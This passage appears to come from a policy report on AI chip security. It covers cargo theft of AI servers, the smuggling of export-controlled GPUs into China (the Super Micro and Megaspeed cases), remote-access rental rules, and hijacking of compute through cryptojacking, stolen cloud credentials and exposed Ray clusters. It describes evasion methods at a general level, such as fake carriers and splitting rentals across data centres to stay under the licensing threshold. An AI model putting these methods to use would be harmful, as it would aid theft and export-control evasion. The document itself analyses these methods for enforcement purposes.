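The same article describes a man in Salt Lake City who, in September 2025, posed as the driver assigned to take a trailer to El Paso. He agreed to let the shipping company track his phone, but the signal stopped about an hour from El Paso, and the trailer turned up empty in Irwindale, near Los Angeles. It had carried 40 AI server racks and 108,230 memory modules, together worth $31 million. Forty NVL72 racks would weigh more than 50 tonnes, far too much for one trailer, so the stolen racks were probably lighter or partly empty, and memory may have made up much of the value.

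The largest load reported in 2026 was worth $38 million and also disappeared in Reno, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*. This theft is separate from the one in July 2025.

Gerardo Pachuca, a freight security consultant, told WIRED that two trucks left Silicon Valley for Southern California in summer 2026, each followed by an escort car. Another driver rear-ended one escort and fled, and a second car hit the other escort and sent it spinning. Both trucks drove on and never arrived. TechSpot noted that WIRED could not independently verify Pachuca's account, although two other people in the industry had heard of the attacks.

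Pachuca also spoke to NBC, which described two thefts in which thieves rammed the escort vehicles. One shipment was $13 million of equipment bound for Georgia, and the other was a $10 million server rack bound for Texas. Searchers found the Georgia-bound trailer empty a few days later. Tom's Hardware places a $13 million theft near the Mojave Desert in June, on a plausible route out of Silicon Valley. The WIRED and NBC accounts could describe the same two thefts, so counting four would be a mistake. The accounts also differ about the escorts, since Wilkins mentions an unmarked police car, while the WIRED passage in Daring Fireball's *Organized Thieves Are Targeting AI Server Chips With Violent Highway Hijackings* (2026) says private security staff drove the escort vehicles.

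On 29 August 2026, a truck with a food transport company's logo collected six pallets of Nvidia hardware in Oakland, California, for delivery to Fort Worth, Texas. It stopped several times for hours at a time, and investigators lost its trail in San Bernardino County. The victim reported the theft to police on 13 September, and the case became public in early November. According to *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas* (Brink, 2026), police have confirmed that they are investigating a grand theft, but not the reported value of $11.4 million, the exact goods or the method. They had announced no arrests or recoveries by 9 November.

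Nobody has said publicly what was on the six pallets. They could have held B300 servers, since $11.4 million would buy about 21 at the lawful price, and six pallets could carry their combined weight of 3 tonnes.

### How thieves get the goods, and what stops them

In her testimony, Lemm divided cargo theft into straight theft, in which thieves physically take the goods, and strategic theft, which relies on deception. The July 2025 theft in Reno was straight theft and the one in Salt Lake City was strategic. The cases in which escorts were rammed may combine both, because Pachuca and two other industry figures suspect the truck drivers were involved.

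#### Impersonated carriers

Shippers often hire trucks through brokers and may never have met the driver who arrives. A criminal group can pose as an established haulier using forged papers or stolen login details. It can also buy a small haulage company to get its federal registration number and good record. The group then accepts a load under the haulier's name and drives away with it. CargoNet classes deceptive collections as fictitious pickups, and their share of incidents recently rose from 18% to roughly 25%. The share can rise without an increase in their number. In the second quarter of 2026, fictitious pickups fell slightly from 165 to 158, while incidents classed as theft fell from 488 to 378.

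The usual defence is to check the carrier before giving it the load. Verisk reported that these checks were working and that criminals had responded by stealing or buying genuine identities. Pachuca said the trucks in the rammed-escort cases used recently sold carrier numbers, which a check of the federal register alone might not flag. A recent change of owner is a better warning sign than a missing record. Shippers can also check the driver at the gate. One of Pachuca's clients began scanning driving licences to catch fake identities.

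#### Compromised freight accounts

In April 2026, the FBI described how criminals break into the booking system for freight. They email brokers and carriers from addresses that resemble those of real companies. When someone falls for one of these emails, the criminals install remote-access software and take over the firm's accounts. They then post fraudulent listings on load boards, the online marketplaces where brokers offer shipments to hauliers, and accept real shipments in the victim's name. Random Chaos' *FBI*, which summarises the warning, attributes losses of nearly $725 million to cyber-enabled theft. That figure is CargoNet's 2025 total for all cargo crime, so it greatly overstates the losses from this method alone.

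A compromised account also lets criminals redirect a load that an honest driver is already carrying. Checking the carrier doesn't prevent this, because the carrier is genuine. Carrier Atlas recommends that a driver who receives new directions call the shipper on a number obtained before the trip, never the one in the message. This takes almost no effort, but it depends on drivers doing it every time, often under pressure to deliver on schedule.

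#### Insiders

Warrick of Overhaul told Rogelberg that criminal groups had recruited drivers and warehouse staff and knew where valuable goods were. The Burlingame thieves, who struck a day before delivery, could have had inside information or could have watched the building. Another client of Pachuca's installed number-plate cameras and found people watching its site for trailers with valuable cargo.

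Leaving loads unmarked hides them from people watching the trucks, but not from insiders who can read the shipping documents. In September 2026 thieves took two trailers from the self-driving truck company PlusAI in Fremont, one of them with Nvidia branding. The trailers held about 40,000 pounds of sand for test drives, and the thieves abandoned them. Police said the thieves thought they were taking Nvidia technology, according to ABC News' *$11.4M shipment of Nvidia cargo stolen in California heist* (2026). A logo on a trailer can attract thieves, but unmarked shipments should still get more than ordinary security. Verisk found that computer shipments worth several million dollars often travel as conventional dry freight, with only the protection that such freight normally gets.

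#### Force

An escort car can watch a truck and call for help, but if the only escort has to stop after a crash, the truck is left unguarded. If the truck driver is part of the plot, no one is left to protect the cargo. Some escort companies now tell their staff to call the police as soon as they suspect someone is following them, without waiting for a collision.

Trackers are the natural backup, but the known cases show that placement matters. The thieves in Reno threw away the trailer's tracker, and the Salt Lake City company relied on a phone in the thief's pocket. In the Texas case, someone manipulated the GPS device. The logistics company FLS Transportation Services puts trackers directly on high-value shipments, which is better because the device stays with the goods when thieves change trailers. A tracker hidden among the pallets should last even longer, though thieves can jam its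 signal or find it when they unpack. Someone also has to be ready to respond. A tracker on the trailer would show nothing unusual if thieves took only part of the load, as many do. Overhaul recorded 20.7% of third-quarter thefts at truck stops, and four in five of those were partial thefts.

#### After the theft

A serial-number blacklist matters only when someone tries to sell or repair the stolen goods. After thieves took 12 tonnes of KitKat bars in March 2026, Nestlé let buyers check batch codes to see whether their chocolate was stolen. Lawful GPU buyers have good reason to make a similar check before spending half a million dollars on a server, but buyers in a country under an export ban have much less, because they have already given up warranty service and technical support. Blacklists therefore probably protect the American resale market more than they deter theft for export. Disabling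 stolen chips would affect both markets, but it carries its own risks.

Insurers are also pressing shippers to use these measures. *Finding the Best Defense to Protect Against Cargo Theft* (Wells, 2026) reported that some insurers had raised rates and deductibles and imposed new conditions on coverage. The chance of punishment seems to do less to prevent theft. Ben Wilkens of the National Motor Freight Traffic Association, a trade body, told WIRED that prosecution rates were low and reporting standards varied between states. Congress is considering a bill to create a national centre where police forces and companies would share intelligence on cargo theft groups.

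### Where stolen hardware goes

The best evidence comes from goods that police have found in the United States. In May 2026 authorities in Southern California announced the seizure of $4 million of allegedly stolen cargo, including data-centre cooling equipment, and arrested one person. In June the California Highway Patrol recovered eight pallets of network switches made for Meta, worth $550,000. That month, officers near Chicago recovered a trailer of copper wire and another with about $1 million of data-centre equipment. The owner of the truck yard said the same driver had dropped off both trailers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves target AI data center supplies in $1.3 million heists*.

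None of these reports lists data-centre GPUs among the recovered goods. They also give a biased picture of where stolen hardware ends up, because American police are much more likely to find it in the United States than in China.

The trailer from Salt Lake City turned up near the Port of Long Beach, one of the world's busiest, and the Oakland truck disappeared in San Bernardino County, also in Southern California. Both locations fit with export by sea. But the region also has a large concentration of warehouses and some of the highest rates of cargo theft in the country, so a group planning to sell the goods locally might well take them there.

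Claims about foreign buyers come mainly from people who sell security, such as Warrick, who says stolen hardware reaches China, Russia and Iran. He may well be right, since restricted chips sell at a premium abroad, but Rogelberg reported no specific stolen shipment that had arrived in any of those countries. Olaf Groth, who teaches at UC Berkeley's business school, was more cautious about the Oakland load and told ABC News that "we don't know where these chips are going".

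The goods thieves choose suggest that ordinary resale is part of the motive. In January 2026 Verisk expected thieves to keep targeting memory modules, storage drives and enterprise computing equipment. Many of these parts fit a wide range of machines, and a memory shortage makes them easy to sell domestically, without smuggling them abroad. Keith Lewis, who runs operations at CargoNet, said in April 2026 that transnational groups preferred goods that sell easily online.

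Some stolen GPUs have probably reached China, given the prices there, but they can account for only a small part of the supply. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing stock. Rogelberg noted that Epoch did not attribute these chips to cargo theft. Even if Overhaul's entire $150 million in thefts had been B300 GPUs, it would amount to only about 2,200 of them at the lawful price. If each B300 is equivalent to three H100s, that is about 2% of Epoch's lowest estimate. Unreported thefts would raise the figure, but most of the restricted chips in China were almost certainly bought rather than stolen.

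## Diversion of lawfully sold chips

When someone diverts chips after a lawful sale, the server builder, the reseller and the freight company have all been paid, so none of them has a loss to report to police or insurers. Without those reports, nobody can compile a count of diversions comparable to CargoNet's count of cargo thefts.

Authorities have to look for diversion themselves. They can compare a company's purchases with the servers in its data halls, or notice that it is buying more than it could plausibly use. Sometimes they pursue a related offence. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but its police can investigate a buyer who makes false declarations to obtain servers.

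Sales figures by country are of limited help in tracing chips, because a customer's billing address is a poor guide to where the hardware went. In a timeline of GPU export controls, Burke and Benson quote Nvidia's disclosure that customers with billing addresses in Singapore provided 18% of its revenue in the year to January 2025, while shipments to Singapore made up less than 2%. This gap is not evidence of smuggling. Nvidia explained that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing.

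### From front company to final user

A typical route has five stages, though smugglers can skip or repeat some of them.

1. A front company places the order. Someone with customers in China sets up or recruits a firm that can lawfully buy chips, and the firm names itself as the end user.
2. A server builder or distributor fills the order. It checks the customer and the stated use, but the customer may have forged the documents.
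3. A reseller may buy the servers and sell them on. Each resale puts another company between the original seller and the final user.
4. The servers arrive in a third country with a genuine data-centre industry, where a large order attracts little attention. A logistics firm repackages them and sends them on.
5. The final user in China installs them. These users include blacklisted Chinese universities, according to purchasing records described by Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

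A Chinese company may be able to obtain chips through a subsidiary abroad, without needing a front company. Quartz (2026) described concerns that Chinese AI companies operating in countries such as Malaysia had obtained Blackwell chips through subsidiaries without the necessary licences. The law had become unclear in May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that sellers still needed a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates the requirement to November 2023 and explains that it applies wherever the subsidiary operates.

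Chips sold to a subsidiary in Malaysia may never leave Malaysia. A location check would then match the paperwork, even though the buyer was not allowed to have the chips.

### What a seller has to know

Under US export regulations, the "knowledge" that makes a seller liable for a later diversion includes awareness of a high probability that it will happen. Investigators can infer this awareness when a seller consciously disregards facts it knows or deliberately avoids learning others. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS guidance warns exporters not to "self-blind" by cutting themselves off from relevant information.

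Suppose a new company with no data centre orders 500 servers, and they end up in China. The seller may be liable if it asked no questions, because the order was suspicious, but probably not if it asked for a lease, a power contract and photographs of the site and received convincing forgeries. The standard therefore gives sellers much more reason to investigate their immediate customers than to find out what happens two or three sales later.

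Under the present standard, when each company in a resale chain can show that it believed its buyer, the only people left to punish may be abroad. BIS can fine a foreign reseller without another government's help, but a criminal trial normally requires an arrest or extradition. Making sellers liable for every diversion would change that, but they would then be liable for the actions of strangers they had no means of checking, and might refuse to supply small resellers at all.

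Large companies raise a further difficulty, because a salesperson may know things that the compliance department does not.

### The Super Micro indictment

On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three men tied to the server builder Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company in 1993 and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which told Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters that it had cooperated with investigators.

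The following allegations come from the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. No court has tested them, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To get the orders approved inside Super Micro, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user.

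Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. That is more than three times the value of all the AI equipment thefts Overhaul has recorded.

To hide the servers' absence from inspectors, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers at places where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, about three months after the $510 million of shipments. The defendants later used some of the same replicas for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Before that inspection, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded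 them doing it. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection.

If the allegations are true, the scheme defeated two separate controls. One of Super Micro's founders was allegedly helping the customer deceive the company's compliance staff, and anyone who counted boxes and compared serial numbers would have found the order complete.

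On 8 December, prosecutors unsealed an expanded indictment that added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. They allege that he arranged shipments to China and used his own companies to hide the real customers (Justice Department, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). The department told reporters that one of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). Shao faces three conspiracy charges with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison. Liaw is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao remain fugitives, which illustrates how hard it is to enforce the law against people abroad.

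### Megaspeed

In the new charges, prosecutors also allege that Shao financed purchases of Nvidia servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its customers, and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. This appears to be the first time US law enforcement has formally linked Megaspeed to smuggling, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). All three defendants are individuals, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

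Megaspeed grew in three years from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company into one of Asia's largest buyers of advanced American chips, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) put its reported purchases of Nvidia chips at more than $4.8 billion over two years. Fast growth is common among neoclouds and proves little on its own, but growth like this should lead a seller to ask questions.

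The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In February 2025, police and customs officers in Singapore began their own inquiry into possible false declarations by Megaspeed and several other companies. The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then been sent elsewhere. US investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. According to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026), US officials later inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who left at the end of August.

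In February 2026, Singapore's police concluded that there was insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence. They also judged that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, and Singapore barred her from returning. The conclusion does not clear Megaspeed. Koh (2026), in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*, reports that the authorities cited limited information from abroad, having received little help with their questions about Super Micro, and were still investigating Megaspeed and six other people in November.

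AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist on 23 November. Blacklisting is an administrative decision, not a conviction. Megaspeed says that it takes export controls "extremely seriously" and has hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs. An independent inventory could resolve many of the open questions if the inspectors switch the machines on rather than just count them.

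### Nvidia's admission and its defence

In testimony on 3 December 2026, five days before prosecutors announced the new charges, Jensen Huang told the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia had long denied this, and NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described the statement as Huang's first public acknowledgement.

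Huang admitted that smuggling happens but did not accept that Nvidia had broken the law. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them or would divert them. He argued that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened at the level of Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". He also said that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from the press. When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying about smuggling, he replied that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

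This defence closely follows the legal standard, since a seller without knowledge is not liable for what happens after resale. But knowledge includes deliberately ignoring warning signs, so Nvidia's sincere belief would not be enough if it had avoided finding out. Huang testified that he first learned of the US investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, but Nvidia kept the company as a customer until June 2025. He said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after its inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look inside some boxes.

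An investigation does not prove that a customer is guilty, and Nvidia did eventually act on its concerns. It is unclear how much Nvidia sold to Megaspeed after learning of the investigation, and what checks it made before each sale. Huang's personal relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), which he acknowledged at the hearing, gave senators another reason to ask about these sales. He denied giving her confidential information. Scribner (2026) reported in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law.

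### How many chips smugglers have moved

Because nobody reports diversions, researchers infer the total from incomplete evidence. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents is more useful now because it runs to the end of 2025 and allows for differences in chip performance. Subtracting one estimate from the other would not give a figure for 2025, because the first is a number of chips and the second is a measure of computing power.

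Epoch's upper figure is more than five times its lower one, and their geometric mean is about 680,000. Epoch also estimated that smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing stock. If that is right, smuggling has made the stock 50% larger than it would otherwise have been.

The criminal cases allow a rough check. It assumes that an eight-GPU server cost $300,000 with H100s and $400,000 with Blackwell chips, and that one Blackwell GPU does the work of three H100s. These are round numbers chosen for illustration.

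| Purchases | If all H100 servers | If all Blackwell servers |
|---|---|---|
| Company-1, $2.5 billion | 67,000 H100 equivalents | 150,000 H100 equivalents |
| Megaspeed, $4.8 billion | 128,000 H100 equivalents | 288,000 H100 equivalents |

Together, these purchases come to between 195,000 and 438,000 H100 equivalents. The number smuggled is probably lower, because Megaspeed may have kept many of its chips and the two sums may overlap. Epoch's lower figure therefore looks plausible even without a vast hidden trade. Its upper figure would require several more networks of this size. Some may exist, since US authorities said in November that they had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. But the chips in the public cases total far fewer than 1.6 million.

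### Renting chips abroad

Instead of smuggling chips, a barred company can rent them abroad. Its staff send data and programs over the internet, and the chips run them in the host country. Senator Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers doing this in Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Renting can be far cheaper than smuggling. At $7.19 per GPU-hour, renting a B300 server continuously for a year costs about $504,000. The $3 million that a server cost in China in early December would pay for almost six years of rental abroad. But the renter has less control, because the data-centre operator can cut off access and the host country's authorities can inspect the building.

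US rules had concentrated on shipments of hardware. In announcing new restrictions in November 2026, BIS (2026) said they would stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the existing ones. Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule, which took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main requirements:

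- Anyone exporting or transferring advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Linked data centres count as one.
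- Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may face future export restrictions.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence whoever rents them, with an exception for qualifying buyers that have a US headquarters or parent.

An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers. A few hundred Blackwell GPUs would also reach it. That much compute is far too little to train a leading model quickly, but enough for a substantial research project.

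The rule applies to the movement of chips because BIS has clear authority over exports, while its power over rental contracts is less certain. It also covers later changes of use, so an operator that buys chips to serve local customers and then switches to Chinese customers may need a licence, even if it was not a party to the original export. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements open to challenge. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reported that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill to regulate remote access. Nvidia has since urged Congress to write the new rules into law.

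Front companies could evade the rule much as they evade controls on hardware, by renting chips on behalf of a hidden customer. A Chinese developer could also stay below the limit by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unlinked data centres. This would work much better for running many copies of a finished model than for training one large model, which requires the chips to exchange data constantly.

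The rule also burdens lawful customers. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with a hub in Malaysia, complained that it could end up "vilifying an entire region", according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. His customers had already passed background checks and now faced another layer of compliance, but he supported safeguards to keep chips from bad actors.

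Closing the rental market could make smuggling more attractive, because a barred company that loses its rented chips may try to buy some. That would make oversight harder, since rented chips sit in a known building with an operator who keeps customer records, whereas smuggled ones may disappear from every record outside China. The United States could instead allow rentals with strict customer checks, but it would then supply computing power to the companies it is trying to hold back. It has accepted a similar trade-off for the H200, whose exporters to China must screen customers and guard against unauthorised remote use, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

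### Whether the controls justify the black market

Supporters and critics of the controls agree that some smuggling happens. They disagree about how much computing power China would have without the controls, and whether the difference justifies the resulting crime and evasion.

Supporters of the controls can point to the export premium, which leaves Chinese companies with far fewer servers for their money. Introl reports that the controls have widened the gap in computing power between the United States and China, though a vendor's blog is weak evidence for such a large claim. In April 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called for tighter controls and better enforcement, citing smugglers who had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive electronics. Both companies had a commercial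 interest in the argument, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them. The cases that followed involved pallets of entire servers rather than small parcels.

Nvidia's more serious objection is that controls encourage other countries to build alternatives. In January 2025, it warned that the Biden administration's proposed worldwide limits would push buyers towards other technologies. Chinese chipmakers do gain customers when Nvidia cannot sell, but their hardware was still well behind in April 2025, when Huawei reportedly expected its next chip to be about as powerful as Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022. Controls may therefore slow China for several years but speed up its chip industry later. The balance depends on how quickly Chinese factories improve and how much a delay of a few years matters for AI.

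Epoch's estimate gives some support to both sides. If a third of China's computing stock is smuggled, the controls have serious gaps. But Chinese companies would almost certainly have bought more chips in an open market than they smuggled. Since Nvidia was already selling everything it could make, many of the extra chips would otherwise have gone to buyers elsewhere, so the controls have affected who holds the world's chips more than how many exist.

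The answer also depends on what the controls are for. High prices and unreliable supply are a serious obstacle to a company that wants hundreds of thousands of GPUs, but a much smaller one to a military laboratory with a state budget that needs a few dozen servers. Huang told senators that Nvidia had argued the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology, while prosecutors allege that some of Megaspeed's customers had military ties. If the prosecutors are right, the controls can reduce China's total computing power and still fail to keep chips from the users Washington worries about most.

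## Hijacking of running compute

A hijacked chip stays at its registered address, under its registered owner, while it runs someone else's workload, so inspections and location checks will not reveal the hijacking. Detecting it requires knowing what the chips are running and for whom.

An attack on Bitcoin miners illustrates the problem, although they use specialised machines rather than GPUs. On 20 November 2026, attackers redirected the work of more than 1,000 mining sites, mainly in Europe, in four episodes of 6 to 49 minutes. According to InternetUA's *Понад 1000 біткоїн-ферм постраждали від масштабної хакерської атаки* (2026), the machines kept running normally while the attackers collected the rewards, so the owners may not have noticed. The attackers interfered with the traffic between the machines and the service that pays the miners, without breaking into the machines themselves.

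### Four forms of hijacking

#### Covert cryptocurrency mining

Some cryptocurrencies pay new coins for mining, which means performing large numbers of repetitive calculations. Mining suits a hijacker because it needs no customer and the coins are easy to move.

Between December 2020 and May 2021, a former employee of Digital River, a Minnesota e-commerce company, used its Amazon cloud account to mine the cryptocurrency Ether every night from 6 pm to 7 am. The mining cost the company more than $45,000 and earned him just over $7,000, according to *Minnesota Man Pleads Guilty in “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Minnesota, though TodayOnChain's *Minnesota Man Avoids Jail Time for Cryptojacking Former Workplace* puts his earnings at $5,895. He received three years' probation.

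Covert mining continues. *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in July that miners were exploiting AI gateways, the software that passes a company's requests to AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes a larger outbreak. But many servers have no GPUs, so the number of infected machines is a poor guide to how much AI compute miners have taken.

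#### Stolen cloud and model credentials

Cloud companies recognise their customers by passwords, keys and access tokens. A thief who obtains these credentials can start machines on the customer's account or send requests to a large language model (LLM) at the customer's expense. Security researchers call the theft of model access LLMjacking.

Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in one of them, a reseller shifted almost $1 million in model costs to a victim while charging its own customers about $60 a month for unlimited access. A lawful reseller would have to sell nearly 17,000 monthly subscriptions at that price to cover the bill. In another case, attackers made more than 500,000 model requests in under eight hours. Some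 victims were charged over $100,000 in a single day, and several had never activated the AI services they were billed for.

In these cases the chips belong to the cloud or AI company, which has agreed to serve the account. The account holder loses money or paid-for capacity, and the provider's records show the wrong user. Credentials for a finished model let the thief run it, usually with the provider's safeguards in place, but not train a new one. Credentials for a cloud account that can start GPU servers are more worrying for compute governance, because the thief can run any program on those servers.

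#### Takeover of exposed cluster software

Ray, a widely used open-source program, divides AI jobs among a cluster of linked machines. Its maintainers intend it for closed networks and leave security to the surrounding system, but some users connect it to the internet without protection. Outsiders can then submit their own jobs.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign that used this weakness to mine cryptocurrency and steal data. It may have begun in September 2024 and was still active in November 2025. The attackers looked for clusters with Nvidia A100s, which rented for $3 to $4 an hour each. At those rates, hijacking one eight-GPU server would take $576 to $768 of computing time a day. Nobody has published a total loss. Several groups were competing for the same clusters, and they shut down their rivals' mining programs and the owners' work.

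Estimates of how many Ray clusters are at risk vary widely. Lumelsky and Elbaz, of the security company Oligo, counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, including some decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers. Daily Security Review's *ShadowRay 2.0 Botnet Campaign Exploits Ray Clusters for Cryptomining* puts the number at just over 5,000. Both figures count machines that outsiders can reach, only some of which attackers had taken over.

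#### Insiders running their own jobs

Insiders can hijack compute by misusing access they already have. In January 2018, CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, hired a contractor to archive data and support software. He used its supercomputers to mine about A$9,400 of cryptocurrency before police searched his home in March. According to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020), he cost the agency at least A$76,000 and took computing time from medical research, climate modelling and the study of pulsars. A court sentenced him to 15 months, to be served in the community.

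### Borderline cases

Hijacking, as defined earlier, leaves the hardware in place and the owner unpaid. Four borderline cases test that definition.

A tenant may lie to get computing time. From January to August 2021, Charles Parks of Nebraska opened many accounts with two cloud providers under various names and company affiliations. He told one provider that he was building a training business for 10,000 students, who did not exist. Parks used more than $3.5 million of computing without paying and mined nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. This counts as hijacking because the providers agreed to a sale and were never paid.

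When a tenant pays in full but lies about the work, this is better called misdeclared use than hijacking. For example, a company might say it is renting 500 GPUs for drug research but secretly use them to train a model that the law forbids. The provider has been deceived, but it has been paid and can close the account. Checks on customers and their workloads might have prevented this, whereas better server security would not have.

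A lawful renter may resell its GPU hours to someone barred from renting directly. Because the owner is paid, this is an evasion of remote-access rules rather than a hijack. As in a hijack, the provider's records list the wrong user, but here they list a real customer whom investigators can question. The provider may also share the blame if it ignored warning signs.

Finally, a government could seize a data centre and run its own work there. If it pays nothing, this fits the definition of hijacking but has little in common with the other cases. Detection is not a problem, because the owner knows at once. The government may have acted lawfully under its own constitution, though other countries may dispute that. Seizure therefore needs its own name and remedies, even though the chips do not move and a list of their locations would remain correct.

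### How scarcity changes the hijacker's choice

The mining cases allow a rough comparison between what hijackers earned and what they cost their victims.

| Case | Victim's cost | Proceeds from mining | Proceeds per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIRO, 2018 | at least A$76,000 | about A$9,400 | 12 cents |
| Digital River, 2020–21 | over $45,000 | over $7,000 | 16 cents |
| Parks, 2021 | over $3.5 million | nearly $1 million | 29 cents |

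Mining wasted most of the value of the stolen time. A day's use of eight B300s was worth about $1,380 at the late-November rent of $7.19 per GPU-hour. A hijacker who could resell that time at half the market rate would make $690, while mining would make between $170 and $390 at the ratios in the table.

The true gap is probably wider. Higher GPU rents raise the income from resale but not the income from mining, which depends on coin prices. Parks and the former Digital River employee both mined ether, which has not been mineable since September 2022. The attackers in the Ray campaign mined Monero, whose calculations suit ordinary processors better than GPUs.

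Resale has its own drawbacks. The seller has to find customers who will trust a criminal with their data, and access can disappear whenever the victim notices. Customers will expect a large discount, and they seem to get one, at $60 a month for unlimited use. The trade is nevertheless well organised. Sysdig, a cloud security company, describes an underground marketplace that sells stolen computing time and model access through Telegram and Discord. Red Sky Alliance reports that one such marketplace offered access to more than 30 LLM providers.

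Scarcity also makes some hijacks harder. The Digital River intruder could work for 13 hours a night because the company left that capacity unused. If an owner uses 60% of a 1,000-GPU cluster, an intruder can take up to 400 GPUs without delaying the owner's jobs. At 95% use, only 50 are free, and a larger theft will slow work that people are waiting for. CSIRO called the police after it noticed a serious loss of performance. Owners who pay high rents also have more reason to ask why a job is late.

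Stealing access to AI models largely avoids this difficulty, because the provider runs the requests across its own huge fleet. The victim's machines don't slow down, and the first sign of trouble may be the bill. A GPU shortage should therefore push hijackers from busy clusters towards accounts with high spending limits. Recent reports fit this prediction, but they would probably look much the same without a shortage, since companies have only recently begun to hold large, valuable accounts for AI models.

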